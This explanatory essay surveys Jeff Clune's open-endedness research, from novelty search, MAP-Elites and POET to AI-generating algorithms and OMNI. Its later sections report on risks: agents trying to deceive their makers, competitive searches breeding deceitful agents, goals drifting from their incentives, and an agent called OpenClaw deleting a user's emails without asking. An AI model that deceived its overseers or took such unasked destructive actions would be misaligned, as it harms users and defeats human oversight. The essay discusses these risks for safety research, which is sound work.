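# Jeff Clune's open-endedness research and his case for it as a route to general AI

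## Searching without a fixed goal, 2008 to 2020

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, studies open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and interesting things without settling on an end point. He argues that the fastest route to general AI may be an open-ended algorithm that keeps inventing problems and solving them, as natural evolution did. Clune, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman did much of the early work behind this claim. All three came to the question through evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that breeds programs by mutation and selection.

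### What counts as open-ended

The informal definition of open-endedness starts from evolution on Earth, which Stanley, Lehman and Soros describe in *Open-endedness* (2017) as a single run of a single algorithm that has lasted billions of years and still produces new kinds of organism. An open-ended process would keep inventing in this way, whereas an ordinary machine-learning program either solves its problem or gets stuck, and then there is no point in running it longer. They concede that what counts as an innovation depends on point of view. Gears on a bicycle, for example, are an innovation only if the world has hills and the rider cares to climb them.

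Seven years later a group at Google DeepMind put the point of view into the definition itself. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine an observer who watches a system produce one artifact after another and who, after seeing $t$ of them, has a model that predicts the later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that model on artifact number $T$. The system is novel if something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

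$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is learnable if watching it for longer always lowers the expected error, so that $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ for any $t<t'<T$. An open-ended system has to be both novel and learnable.

A television showing random static does not meet the definition of open-endedness, because the observer soon learns the statistics of static and then nothing gets harder to predict. Constantly switching between unrelated channels provides novelty, but the observer cannot learn from it because past channels do not help predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse watching a machine that designs aircraft sees novelty it cannot learn from. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs novel and can learn from them, while an alien who already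 knows everything about aircraft finds nothing new. The choice of error measure reflects what the observer finds interesting, so the definition mostly shifts the old worry about subjectivity to that choice rather than removing it.

No real observer or system will meet those inequalities forever, and Hughes and colleagues allow for a time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned from a huge pool of generated 3-D tasks. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they count it as open-ended over a month.

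### Deception and novelty search

The algorithms began with a more modest problem: chasing a goal can be a bad way to reach it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a robot starts ten metres from the exit of a maze, and the search scores each controller by how close to the exit the robot finishes. One corridor runs straight towards the exit but ends at a wall two metres short. The only way out first leads back to a point fourteen metres from the exit. Controllers that drive the robot into the dead end get the best scores, so the search breeds from them, and their offspring end up at the same wall. A controller that takes the robot back scores worse than one that never moves it, so the search discards it.

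This is deception, in which following the score leads the search away from the best solution. The discarded controller was a stepping stone, a result that makes a later one reachable but often doesn't resemble it.

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, first published in 2008, was to drop the score. Their algorithm, novelty search, describes each controller by its behaviour, which in a maze can be just where the robot finishes. It keeps an archive of past behaviours and breeds from the controllers whose behaviour differs most from those in the archive. Early on, robots fill the dead end. After that, another robot at the wall has many close neighbours in the archive and counts as barely novel, while one a few metres down the backward passage counts as very novel. The search spreads through the places a robot can reach until one happens to find the exit.

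Stanley and colleagues argue that novelty search differs from random search because it uses information about how each candidate behaves. They point to an experiment on two-legged robots. Starting from a population that could not walk, novelty search produced walkers that, on average, walked significantly better than those from a conventional search for good walking. The method is weaker when the space of behaviours is very large, and it doesn't reward improving a behaviour it has already found.

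### MAP-Elites and goal switching

Quality diversity is a family of algorithms that put the score back, but locally: they look for the best solution of each of many different kinds. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain with robot designs. The user picks a measure of performance, say speed, and a few features of interest, say height and weight. Cutting each feature into bands gives a grid. The algorithm then generates some random designs, measures them, and puts each in the cell for its height and weight, keeping only the fastest where several land in the same cell. Here is a small grid at that stage, with invented speeds in metres per second:

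| | Light | Middling | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | empty | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Medium height | 0.5 | 0.3 | empty |
| Short | 0.6 | empty | 0.1 |

The algorithm then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, copies the design in it with a random change, and measures the copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the design already there.

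Suppose the algorithm picks the tall, medium-weight robot and shortens its legs. The new robot is short, medium-weight, and slow, with a speed of 0.2. The algorithm keeps it because its cell was empty, though a search for the fastest robot overall would have discarded it. Later, a change to this robot thickens its body and produces a short, heavy robot with a speed of 0.3, which replaces the robot with a speed of 0.1 in the bottom right corner. The best short, heavy robot now descends from a tall one. Clune's group calls this goal switching, where a solution developed for one problem replaces the existing solution to another because it performs better.

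Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall solution than algorithms that look only for the best one, because it explores more of the search space. They called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment, so the claim needs support from other work. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune provided some when they found that searching all the cells together with MAP-Elites produced better solutions in the cells than running a separate search for each one.

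Visitors to Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory, bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's Innovation Engine gives that choice to a neural network that has learned to recognise everyday objects. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that the engine keeps one champion image for each class of object, the one the network labels with most confidence. It makes variants of a champion and tests each variant against the champions of every class. Good images often descended from images in unrelated classes, and for some classes the search could not succeed without those detours.

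A six-legged robot that learned to limp brought quality diversity to a wider public. Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret described it in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), which *Nature* put on its cover in May 2015. According to Clune's slides from a 2019 talk, they sorted gaits by the share of time each of the six legs touched the ground. MAP-Elites then ran 40 million simulated trials on an undamaged robot and filled a map with about 13,000 different gaits. When the real robot was damaged, it used the map to predict how well each gait would work. It tried a promising gait and, if that went badly, lowered its predictions for similar gaits and moved to a different part of the map. It stopped once a tested gait performed at least 90 per cent as well as the best it still predicted for any other.

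The robot recovered in under two minutes and fewer than ten trials. Without the map, the same trial-and-error method found no working controller, which is good evidence that the variety stored in the map made recovery possible. The team first had to run 40 million simulated trials, but only once per robot.

### Uber AI Labs and Go-Explore

Clune was then at the University of Wyoming and also worked for a start-up, Geometric Intelligence. Uber bought the start-up and turned it into Uber AI Labs, where Clune was a founding member and research manager from 2017 to 2019. He had published with Stanley as early as 2011, and at Uber the two worked in the same laboratory as Lehman, with access to the company's computers. On 18 December 2017, Stanley and Clune (2017) announced five papers from the team in *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution*, arguing that evolution could also train large neural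 networks. The essay on open-endedness by Stanley, Lehman and Soros appeared the next day.

Go-Explore applied the archive to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The team tested it on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must take hundreds of precise actions between rewards. They announced the method on Uber's engineering blog in 2018, described it in *Go-Explore* (2019) and refined it in *First return, then explore*, which *Nature* published in 2021. In that paper, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier algorithms failed because they did not keep track of promising places they had reached, and because they took random actions on the way back to a place, so they often never arrived.

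Go-Explore stores the game states it has reached, grouping screens that look alike when shrunk to a coarse image. It picks a stored state, restores the game to that point, plays random moves from there, and stores any new states it reaches. A better route to a known state replaces the old one. In a second phase, a neural network learns from the best routes while the game adds random disturbances, so that the network cannot just memorise key presses.

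The trained networks averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human. When the researchers sorted states by room, position, level and keys held, the mean rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Much of this depends on being able to reload a saved game, which is impossible in the physical world. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a variant that returns to a stored state through its own actions instead of reloading it.

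### POET: inventing the problems as well

All these searches eventually run out of new things to find. A maze has a limited number of places to end up in, and there are only so many sensible ways to walk. Stanley and colleagues expected novelty search and quality diversity to stop producing anything interesting within days, because both look for new solutions in an environment that doesn't change. In nature, new solutions change the environment. Trees were one solution to the problem of staying alive, and once they existed, reaching their leaves became a problem that giraffes could solve.

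POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, creates environments and trains agents to solve them in the same run. It maintains a list of pairs, each with one environment and one agent, and starts from a single flat course and an untrained neural network. Then it loops:

1. At intervals it takes environments whose agents score at least 200 and randomly perturbs their settings, for instance by making the gaps wider, to produce up to 512 candidates.
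2. It drops any candidate on which the starting agent scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest it favours the ones least like the environments it has already seen. When the list is full, the oldest pairs leave.
3. Every agent trains for one step in its own environment.
4. At intervals it tries the agents in one another's environments, both as they are and after one step of training there. Where a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over. This is goal switching again.

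The training step is an evolution strategy. It makes $n = 512$ noisy copies of the agent's weights $\theta$, runs each copy through the environment, and shifts the weights towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\left(s_1\epsilon_1 + s_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + s_n\epsilon_n\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the random noise in copy $i$, $s_i$ is that copy's score, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Any other reinforcement-learning method could replace this one.

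Wang and colleagues tested POET on a simulated two-legged walker that crosses a two-dimensional landscape of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 points for a fall. It solved a course if it reached the far end with at least 230 points. In the main experiment, they ran POET three times, and each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

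They then took courses that POET had invented and solved, and tried to solve them by other methods. Training directly on a hard course failed badly. The best scores from five attempts on each course were 17.9 on one with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The reward was plainly deceptive. Falling carried a penalty of 100 and standing still carried none, so the walkers learned to go forward a little and stop in front of the first serious obstacle.

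The other control was a curriculum. It began on flat ground and made the obstacles harder in small steps towards the target course, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. The researchers graded target courses by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps of at least 2.4 units, gaps of at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5, compared with 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0 in the standard hard version of the task. The curriculum often worked on courses that met one threshold but fell short on those that met two or all three.

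This is limited evidence for POET. It never had to reach a course that somebody else had chosen, because the targets came from its own list of successes, and Wang and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee reaching a given target. The curriculum received only as much training as POET had used on the direct line of ancestors behind each target, so the training on POET's other branches went uncounted. The curriculum also made its obstacles harder at random, and a patient human teacher might have done better. The experiment does show that a simple training method could learn these skills, though not on its own.

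The cleanest evidence for the value of transfer is that with step 4 switched off, POET solved no course that crossed all three thresholds. In one episode that shows why, a walker on flat ground had settled into a shuffle on bent knees, and nothing about that course would have led it to stand. Its copy in a new environment with small stumps kept tripping, and after several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached 349 points with further training, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training.

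In 2019 Clune, Stanley and Lehman gave a half-day tutorial, *Recent Advances in Population-Based Search for Deep Neural Networks*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. The abstract covers quality diversity, open-ended search and compact encodings of large networks. It ends by presenting these methods, combined with meta-learning (systems that learn how to learn), as another path to the field's most ambitious goals. Clune named that path AI-generating algorithms the same year.

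### Enhanced POET and its limit

The original POET compared environments by their settings for stump height, gap width and roughness. That ties the algorithm to one kind of world, and it can reward differences that don't affect a walker. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) replaced this comparison with one that needs no knowledge of the world and counts an environment as new if the agents rank differently in it than in earlier environments.

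In their example, a walker holds one leg in the air. This wastes energy on flat ground, where the walker comes last, but it helps the walker clear the obstacles on a course with high stumps, where it comes first. To compute the measure, the algorithm runs every current and past agent in each environment, clips scores that are too low or too high, and converts the results to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two environments is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks. If three hypothetical walkers rank (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground and (−0.5, 0, 0.5) among stumps, the distance is about 1.41. A gentle slope that doesn't change the ranks is at distance zero from flat ground, even if it looks very different.

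On the old courses, this general measure needed 82 per cent more computation than the hand-made one to reach the same variety and difficulty. The extra computation was worthwhile because the measure allowed a richer encoding of terrain. In the new encoding, a small neural network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Landscapes start flat or sloping and can become arbitrarily complex, because mutation can add nodes and connections to the network.

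Wang and colleagues also tightened the rule for transfers. In the original POET, about half of all attempts to replace an agent succeeded, but many did so by luck. The new rule required a replacement to beat the current agent's best recent score both before and after a step of training. With this rule, the success rate fell to 22 per cent and the system produced equally hard courses with a fifth less computation.

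To measure whether a run was still making progress, Wang and colleagues counted the environments it had created and solved, excluding any that were too easy or too hard when measured against every agent the run had produced. The original POET stopped adding to its count after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version was still adding to its count at 60,000, though a little more slowly in the second half. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the original looks open-ended over a short horizon and the enhanced version over a longer one. Because the enhanced version changed both the algorithm and the terrain encoding, the comparison does not show how much each contributed, though Wang and colleagues attributed the original's stall to its terrain. They also repeated the control experiments with a second training method added. As before, direct training and a gradual curriculum solved environments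 from early in a run but none from late in it.

Wang and colleagues expected the count to stop rising eventually, once the system had produced every kind of ground that the walker could physically cross. They attributed this limit to the domain and called the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded", but their experiments could not test that claim because the domain never changed. In both versions, every environment was a strip of terrain to cross from left to right for a reward that the researchers had fixed in advance, and no mutation could produce a different kind of task.

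## The 2019 case for AI-generating algorithms

POET could only invent new terrain to cross. In the same year, Clune (2019) set out in *AI-GAs* what an algorithm would need to go much further and produce general AI, by which he means AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. He calls such an algorithm an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA.

### The manual path

Clune thought that most machine-learning researchers were on what he called the manual path. They look for the parts of intelligence one by one, and a typical paper adds or refines a single part, such as a kind of memory or a better way to set a network's starting weights. Clune listed more than fifty candidate parts and said the list was far from complete. Somebody eventually has to put the parts together, and he found this second phase daunting and rarely discussed.

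Dozens of parts can be combined in a great many ways. A part may work well with some parts and badly with others, and when the machine fails it is hard to tell which part to adjust. The successful attempts that Clune cites combined only about six to thirteen parts, and even then researchers could not establish what each one contributed. Scientists also tend to work in small teams that publish a few papers a year, but this job might take one very large team years or decades, like the Apollo programme.

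This argument assumes that the number of parts is large. Clune concedes that a few might be enough, but says the work would then look more like the AI-GA approach than like manual engineering. That makes his forecast hard to judge, because a large language model, which can fairly be described as a few hand-made parts and an enormous amount of learning, could count as evidence for either approach.

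### Three pillars

An AI-GA would learn the parts instead. Clune divides the research into three pillars: learning the architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments to learn in.

A neural network's architecture is its layers and how they connect. People had designed most architectures by hand, but search programs were starting to find better ones. When Clune wrote, one of these programs had produced the best-scoring network on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

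Meta-learning, or learning a learning algorithm, uses two loops. In the inner loop, a network learns a task. The outer loop adjusts the network so that it learns the next task better. Clune's group used meta-learning to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old skills as it learns new ones. In their method, ANML, some neurons influence how much others learn, and the outer loop produced a network that could learn 600 tasks in sequence.

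Meta-learning still needs someone to choose the tasks. In the environment pillar, an algorithm makes that choice too, and POET is Clune's example. He considered this pillar the hardest and the least studied.

### Why Clune expected it to win

One of his two main premises is that learned systems tend to replace hand-designed ones. Early researchers in computer vision tried to program the whole system. Later ones wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to let the algorithm learn everything from the raw images, and the results were better and easier to apply to new tasks. Clune expects the same to happen to the learning methods themselves.

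The trend is real, but vision researchers had large sets of labelled photographs and a simple measure of success, the percentage of photographs a system labelled correctly. Nobody has an equivalent of either for general intelligence. The winning networks also still included much human design, such as convolution, which is first on Clune's own list of hand-designed parts.

His other premise is that evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced the human mind, starting from the simplest replicators. Clune therefore calls learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work".

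Clune thought AI-GAs were more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but he was very uncertain. He expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. He admitted that AI-GAs needed computing power that did not yet exist, but they could easily use more as it became available. He argued that even someone who gives AI-GAs a 1 to 5 per cent chance of getting to general AI first should want them funded in proportion to that chance.

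Clune also distinguishes AI-GAs from open-ended algorithms and evolutionary algorithms, which people confuse them with. An AI-GA need not be open-ended, since one built to pass the Turing test would stop once it succeeded. It also need not use evolutionary methods, because its outer loop could follow gradients instead. Clune avoids the evolutionary label partly because many machine-learning researchers had already dismissed those methods.

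### What the environments are for

An environment generator needs a reward. One option, which Clune calls the target-task approach, is to pick a skill and reward the generator for environments that teach it. He thinks this can work when the learner is already close to the skill, but he compares using it for general AI to breeding bacteria for intelligence by giving them IQ tests, an example he takes from Stanley and Lehman. Every bacterium would score zero, so there would be no basis for selecting one over another. Even if scores varied, they would probably be deceptive, meaning that selecting for higher scores would not lead to the goal. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came from radar research.

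He therefore prefers open-ended generation. The algorithm keeps producing new environments and agents that solve them, and general AI eventually emerges as the solution to some of these environments. Nobody has to define intelligence beforehand. Letting agents compete in a fixed world would not be enough, because a program that plays Go against itself forever will never learn to drive or write poetry.

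Clune had not settled on a test for which new environments to keep, but he favoured one with two conditions. Agents from earlier environments should learn the new one faster than agents that start from scratch, and they should still make progress there, which rules out anything too easy or too hard. In an invented example, agents trained on arithmetic master simple algebra in 200 rounds, while untrained agents need 1,000, so algebra passes. A table of random symbols fails if both groups need 1,000 rounds to learn it, because the earlier training didn't help. More of the same arithmetic also fails, because the trained agents have nothing left to learn.

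However, dull environments can also satisfy both conditions, such as an endless series of algebra problems, each with one small new trick. Clune left open how to restrict a generator to environments that people find interesting or that are relevant to real problems.

### Darwin Complete encodings and Generative Teaching Networks

The original POET cannot create a door or a game of chess by varying its stumps, gaps and roughness. Clune calls an encoding Darwin Complete if it can express any possible learning environment. The name echoes "Turing complete", the term for a system that can carry out any computation. His candidate is a neural network that generates the environment. Recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in, are Turing complete, so in theory they could produce anything from labelled pictures to a virtual world with sound and touch.

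Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, built a first version at Uber. Their generator $G$ takes random noise $z$ and a label $y$, say the digit 7, and produces an image. A second network, the learner, trains on these images for a small number of steps $T$. Leaving out a momentum term, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell\big(G(z_t,y_t),\,y_t,\,\theta_t\big)$$

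where $\theta_t$ is the learner's weights after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\ell$ is the learner's error on the generated images. The researchers then test the learner on real images. They trace its error back through all $T$ steps to the generator's weights, and change those weights so that the next learner does better. The images don't have to look real as long as they teach.

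On handwritten digits, a learner trained for 32 steps on generated images was more accurate than one trained for 32 steps on real images. The generated digits looked odd but were often recognisable. The images generated for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, were unrecognisable but still useful for training.

Such and colleagues used the method for architecture search, where training each candidate to see how good it is takes the most computation. They used generated data to compare 800 random designs, then trained the best one fully on real data. Its error was 3.84 per cent, compared with 3.88 per cent for the winner of a search that used real data throughout. That difference is too small to favour either method, but the search with generated data took 0.67 days of processor time instead of 10.

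This is good evidence for the target-task approach. Open-ended generation remained untested, and the only environment the team generated for an acting agent was a simple pole-balancing task. An encoding that can express any environment also gives the search far more possibilities, which makes useful ones harder to find. Clune acknowledged this and suggested that confining the generator to worlds with our laws of physics might be better.

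### What evolution does and doesn't prove

The fact that human intelligence evolved shows that evolution can produce it, but not how much computation that takes or how lucky the Earth was. Shulman and Bostrom examined both questions in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

On computation, they estimated that about $10^{25}$ neurons are alive at any time: $10^{24}$ in insects, raised by a factor of ten to allow for other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate all of that in a single year, a computer would need roughly

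$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}$$

operations per second. With cruder or finer models of the neuron, Shulman and Bostrom gave a range from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed $10^{16}$. Ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten about every 6.7 years, and a century at that pace would only just reach the bottom of the range.

Clune replies that nobody needs to repeat what evolution did. He predicts that researchers will work out what role environments played, abstract it, and save orders of magnitude of computation. His argument has some merit, because evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it consisted of things an engineer could skip, such as arms races between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to estimate the saving, which for all they knew could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude,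 and they doubted that it would be enough. Clune gives no estimate either.

The other gap in the argument is that evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, everyone who wonders about the odds will live on a planet where it did, so our own existence can't rule this out. If the odds are that low, a faithful copy of evolution might have to simulate a vast number of Earths to produce intelligence once.

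How much this matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist, which strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. The fact that humans evolved does not alone settle how easily intelligence evolves under the Self-Sampling Assumption, on which people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers.

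Other species still provide useful evidence. Octopuses, crows and elephants developed memory and tool use independently, and the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature. Humans would exist whether or not octopuses were intelligent, so octopus intelligence is reasonable evidence that evolving a fairly intelligent animal from one with a simple nervous system isn't extraordinarily hard. It tells us less about how hard it was to evolve the nervous system itself, which happened only once, or to get from fairly intelligent animals to human ability. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. For Clune's purposes, the amount of computation required is a bigger problem.

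Rohin Shah, who reviewed Clune's paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, thought the agenda was natural to pursue but suspected that the complexity of the real world had been crucial and would be very hard to simulate. A harsher objection is that the environment pillar is the entire problem, because anything able to generate every lesson a general intelligence needs would itself have to be generally intelligent. Evolution is a counterexample to the strong version of this objection, since no mind designed its environments. But evolution took place in a physical world that nobody had to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. If a fairly simple one were enough, that would help Clune's case a great deal.

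### Hazards of this path

Clune thought AI-GA research more dangerous than the manual approach to AI, and his later lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, still list safety issues unique to it. One is the risk of a sudden jump, since an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process. A scientist might combine the right ingredients with enough computing power and realize it only afterwards. Clune considered this unlikely soon and expected signs of progress beforehand.

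A reader of the Alignment Newsletter replied that a jump was unlikely. The reader thought the process would more likely produce steadily better learners until one tried to deceive its makers and failed, after which they would fix the problem or stop. That is reassuring only if the first serious attempt at deception fails. Gradual progress could also have abrupt effects. Training would need far more hardware than running the finished agents, so whoever succeeded could run a great many of them at once.

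Clune also worried that a search driven by harsh competition may produce violent or deceitful agents, because those traits help them win. If such a search is also the quickest, somebody will have a reason to use it. Shah saw a close parallel with mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser and may have goals of its own. Safety researchers usually discuss this as an unintended result, but an AI-GA is meant to produce a powerful inner system. Shah regretted that Clune proposed no way to reduce the risk.

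Clune partly concedes that opacity is a weakness of the AI-GA approach. Engineers who assemble a machine from parts know something about each part, while an AI-GA would probably produce one very large black box. But existing networks are already so hard to understand that the difference might not matter.

Clune's last concern is that simulated agents could suffer. Animals suffered enormously as human intelligence evolved, and a process modelled on evolution could repeat this if the agents can feel. He asks whether society should ban algorithms that create such suffering, but does not answer the question.

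### Creativity against control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) tried to explain why open-ended systems are hard to steer. They distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, experimenters can usually reward what they want directly, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is a guess about what will stimulate invention, and the agents may develop aims that match neither the reward nor what the experimenter wants. For example, humans evolved under selection for reproduction, but many use birth control.

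Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be good for agents to outgrow the incentives that shaped them, since much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, depends on people not devoting themselves to reproduction. But when people set the incentives, agents that outgrow them might settle on something much worse than justice. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the outcome may depend on whether there are objective moral truths for such agents to discover.

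The evidence on steering is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and mostly propose experiments. Researchers could run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. They could also try to make MAP-Elites fill a chosen set of cells without ever finding a good solution for a forbidden set.

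Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, take a firmer line, and they build it on Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from a future artifact $A$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most harm the observer will accept. A safety check fails over time if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

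They argue that one check before launch is not enough, because an open-ended system will always go on to produce less predictable artifacts, and a later one can fail a check that an earlier one passed. The argument is persuasive, but unpredictable artifacts need not be harmful. For example, a program that endlessly composed surprising tunes would be open-ended and harmless.

Sheth and colleagues also claim a trilemma, in which improving any two of safety, speed and novelty must reduce the third. They give examples but no proof. In one case they discuss, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. This shows how a long-running agent can lose a safety rule, but the immediate cause was the loss of information from memory, which could also happen to an agent with a fixed task.

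Their proposed remedies include overseers that evolve alongside the system, limits on how much each artifact may differ from the last, and searches that stay close to behaviour already known to be safe. The last of these is a particular problem for open-ended search, because it may rule out stepping stones that look nothing like what the system's makers already approve of.

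## Foundation models as judges of what is interesting, from 2021

Clune's 2019 test for new environments had a flaw, because an endless series of near-identical algebra problems would pass it. In 2021 Ingmar Kanitscheider and colleagues showed in Minecraft that an algorithm can reliably measure how fast an agent is learning each task and choose tasks accordingly. That alone does not fix the flaw, because an agent could make real progress forever on uninteresting tasks. Clune's lecture slides give the example of learning to recite pi to 3 digits, then to 18, then to 40.

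Other formulas for what is interesting also fail. An agent rewarded for seeing new things can get stuck in front of television static, and one rewarded for new movements can twitch forever. In his slides, Clune attributes these failures to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He calls identifying interesting tasks automatically the most important problem in open-endedness.

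### OMNI

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model) to judge what is interesting. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing might be able to imitate their judgement. Zhang and colleagues call a model used this way a model of interestingness.

OMNI first measures learning progress. It keeps a running average of the agent's success rate on each task, $p_{\text{recent}}$, and smooths that average again to get a slower one, $p_{\text{gradual}}$. Learning progress is the gap between them:

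$$LP = \left|\,f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\,\right|$$

The function $f$ stretches differences between low success rates, so the first few successes on a hard task have a large effect. OMNI rarely picks tasks the agent always fails or always completes, because they have no gap. Because the formula ignores the sign of the gap, OMNI also returns to tasks the agent is forgetting.

In OMNI, a language model is given a list of the tasks the agent does well and labels the others as interesting or boring. OMNI then multiplies the weight of each boring task, which determines how often the agent practises it, by 0.001. In a hypothetical example, "make a stone pickaxe" and "collect 7 wood" both have a weight of 0.2. If the model labels collecting wood as boring, its weight falls to 0.0002, and the agent practises making the pickaxe 1,000 times as often.

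Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They gave it 15 tasks that they considered interesting, 90 boring ones that repeated these with different numbers, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions. The third world was a realistic kitchen with an unlimited number of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed each new task and wrote code to check whether the agent had done it. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

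| | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20 per cent, or 60 per cent in the kitchen.

In Crafter, OMNI did better even when the count included the boring tasks it had mostly ignored, presumably because an agent that can collect wood once can do it seven times. It also did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' labels instead of the language model's. But the boring tasks there were repeats with a different number, and in further tests they were synonyms, such as "gather wood", or two tasks joined together. Spotting near-duplicates is much easier than recognising a promising new idea. In the kitchen, the two baselines drew on random tasks that were mostly too hard,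 so that result shows that GPT-4 can propose learnable tasks, but not that it can judge which ones are interesting.

Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their method too. A search that optimises hard for a model's approval will eventually find flaws in the model's judgement, so they suggest updating the model with new human ratings.

### OMNI-EPIC

OMNI chose tasks within worlds that people had built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had a language model write the worlds as well. Their algorithm keeps an archive of tasks and repeats these steps:

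1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones the robot failed.
2. A language model reads these and describes a new task in words.
3. A language model turns the description into Python code for the world, the reward, the conditions that end an attempt, and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five chances to fix it.
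4. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it isn't interestingly new, the algorithm discards it.
5. The robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. If the robot passes the test of success, the task enters the archive as learned. If not, the model revises the code and the robot tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, the task enters the archive as failed.

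The robot was a simulated R2-D2 that could drive, turn and jump. One run began with three tasks, including crossing a bridge with gaps. The model proposed a bridge with moving segments, and the robot learned to cross it. The model then combined gaps and moving segments in one bridge. The robot learned to cross that bridge too, after further training of the network that had crossed the moving segments.

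The robot's failures also influenced later tasks. It failed to push a box across a moving platform, and later platform tasks involved no pushing. When it failed to cross a field of rocks and trees, the model wrote an easier version. The new code cut the number of obstacles only from ten to nine, but it arranged them in a grid with clear paths between them and no longer ended the attempt when the robot touched one. The robot learned 16 tasks in this run and failed 6.

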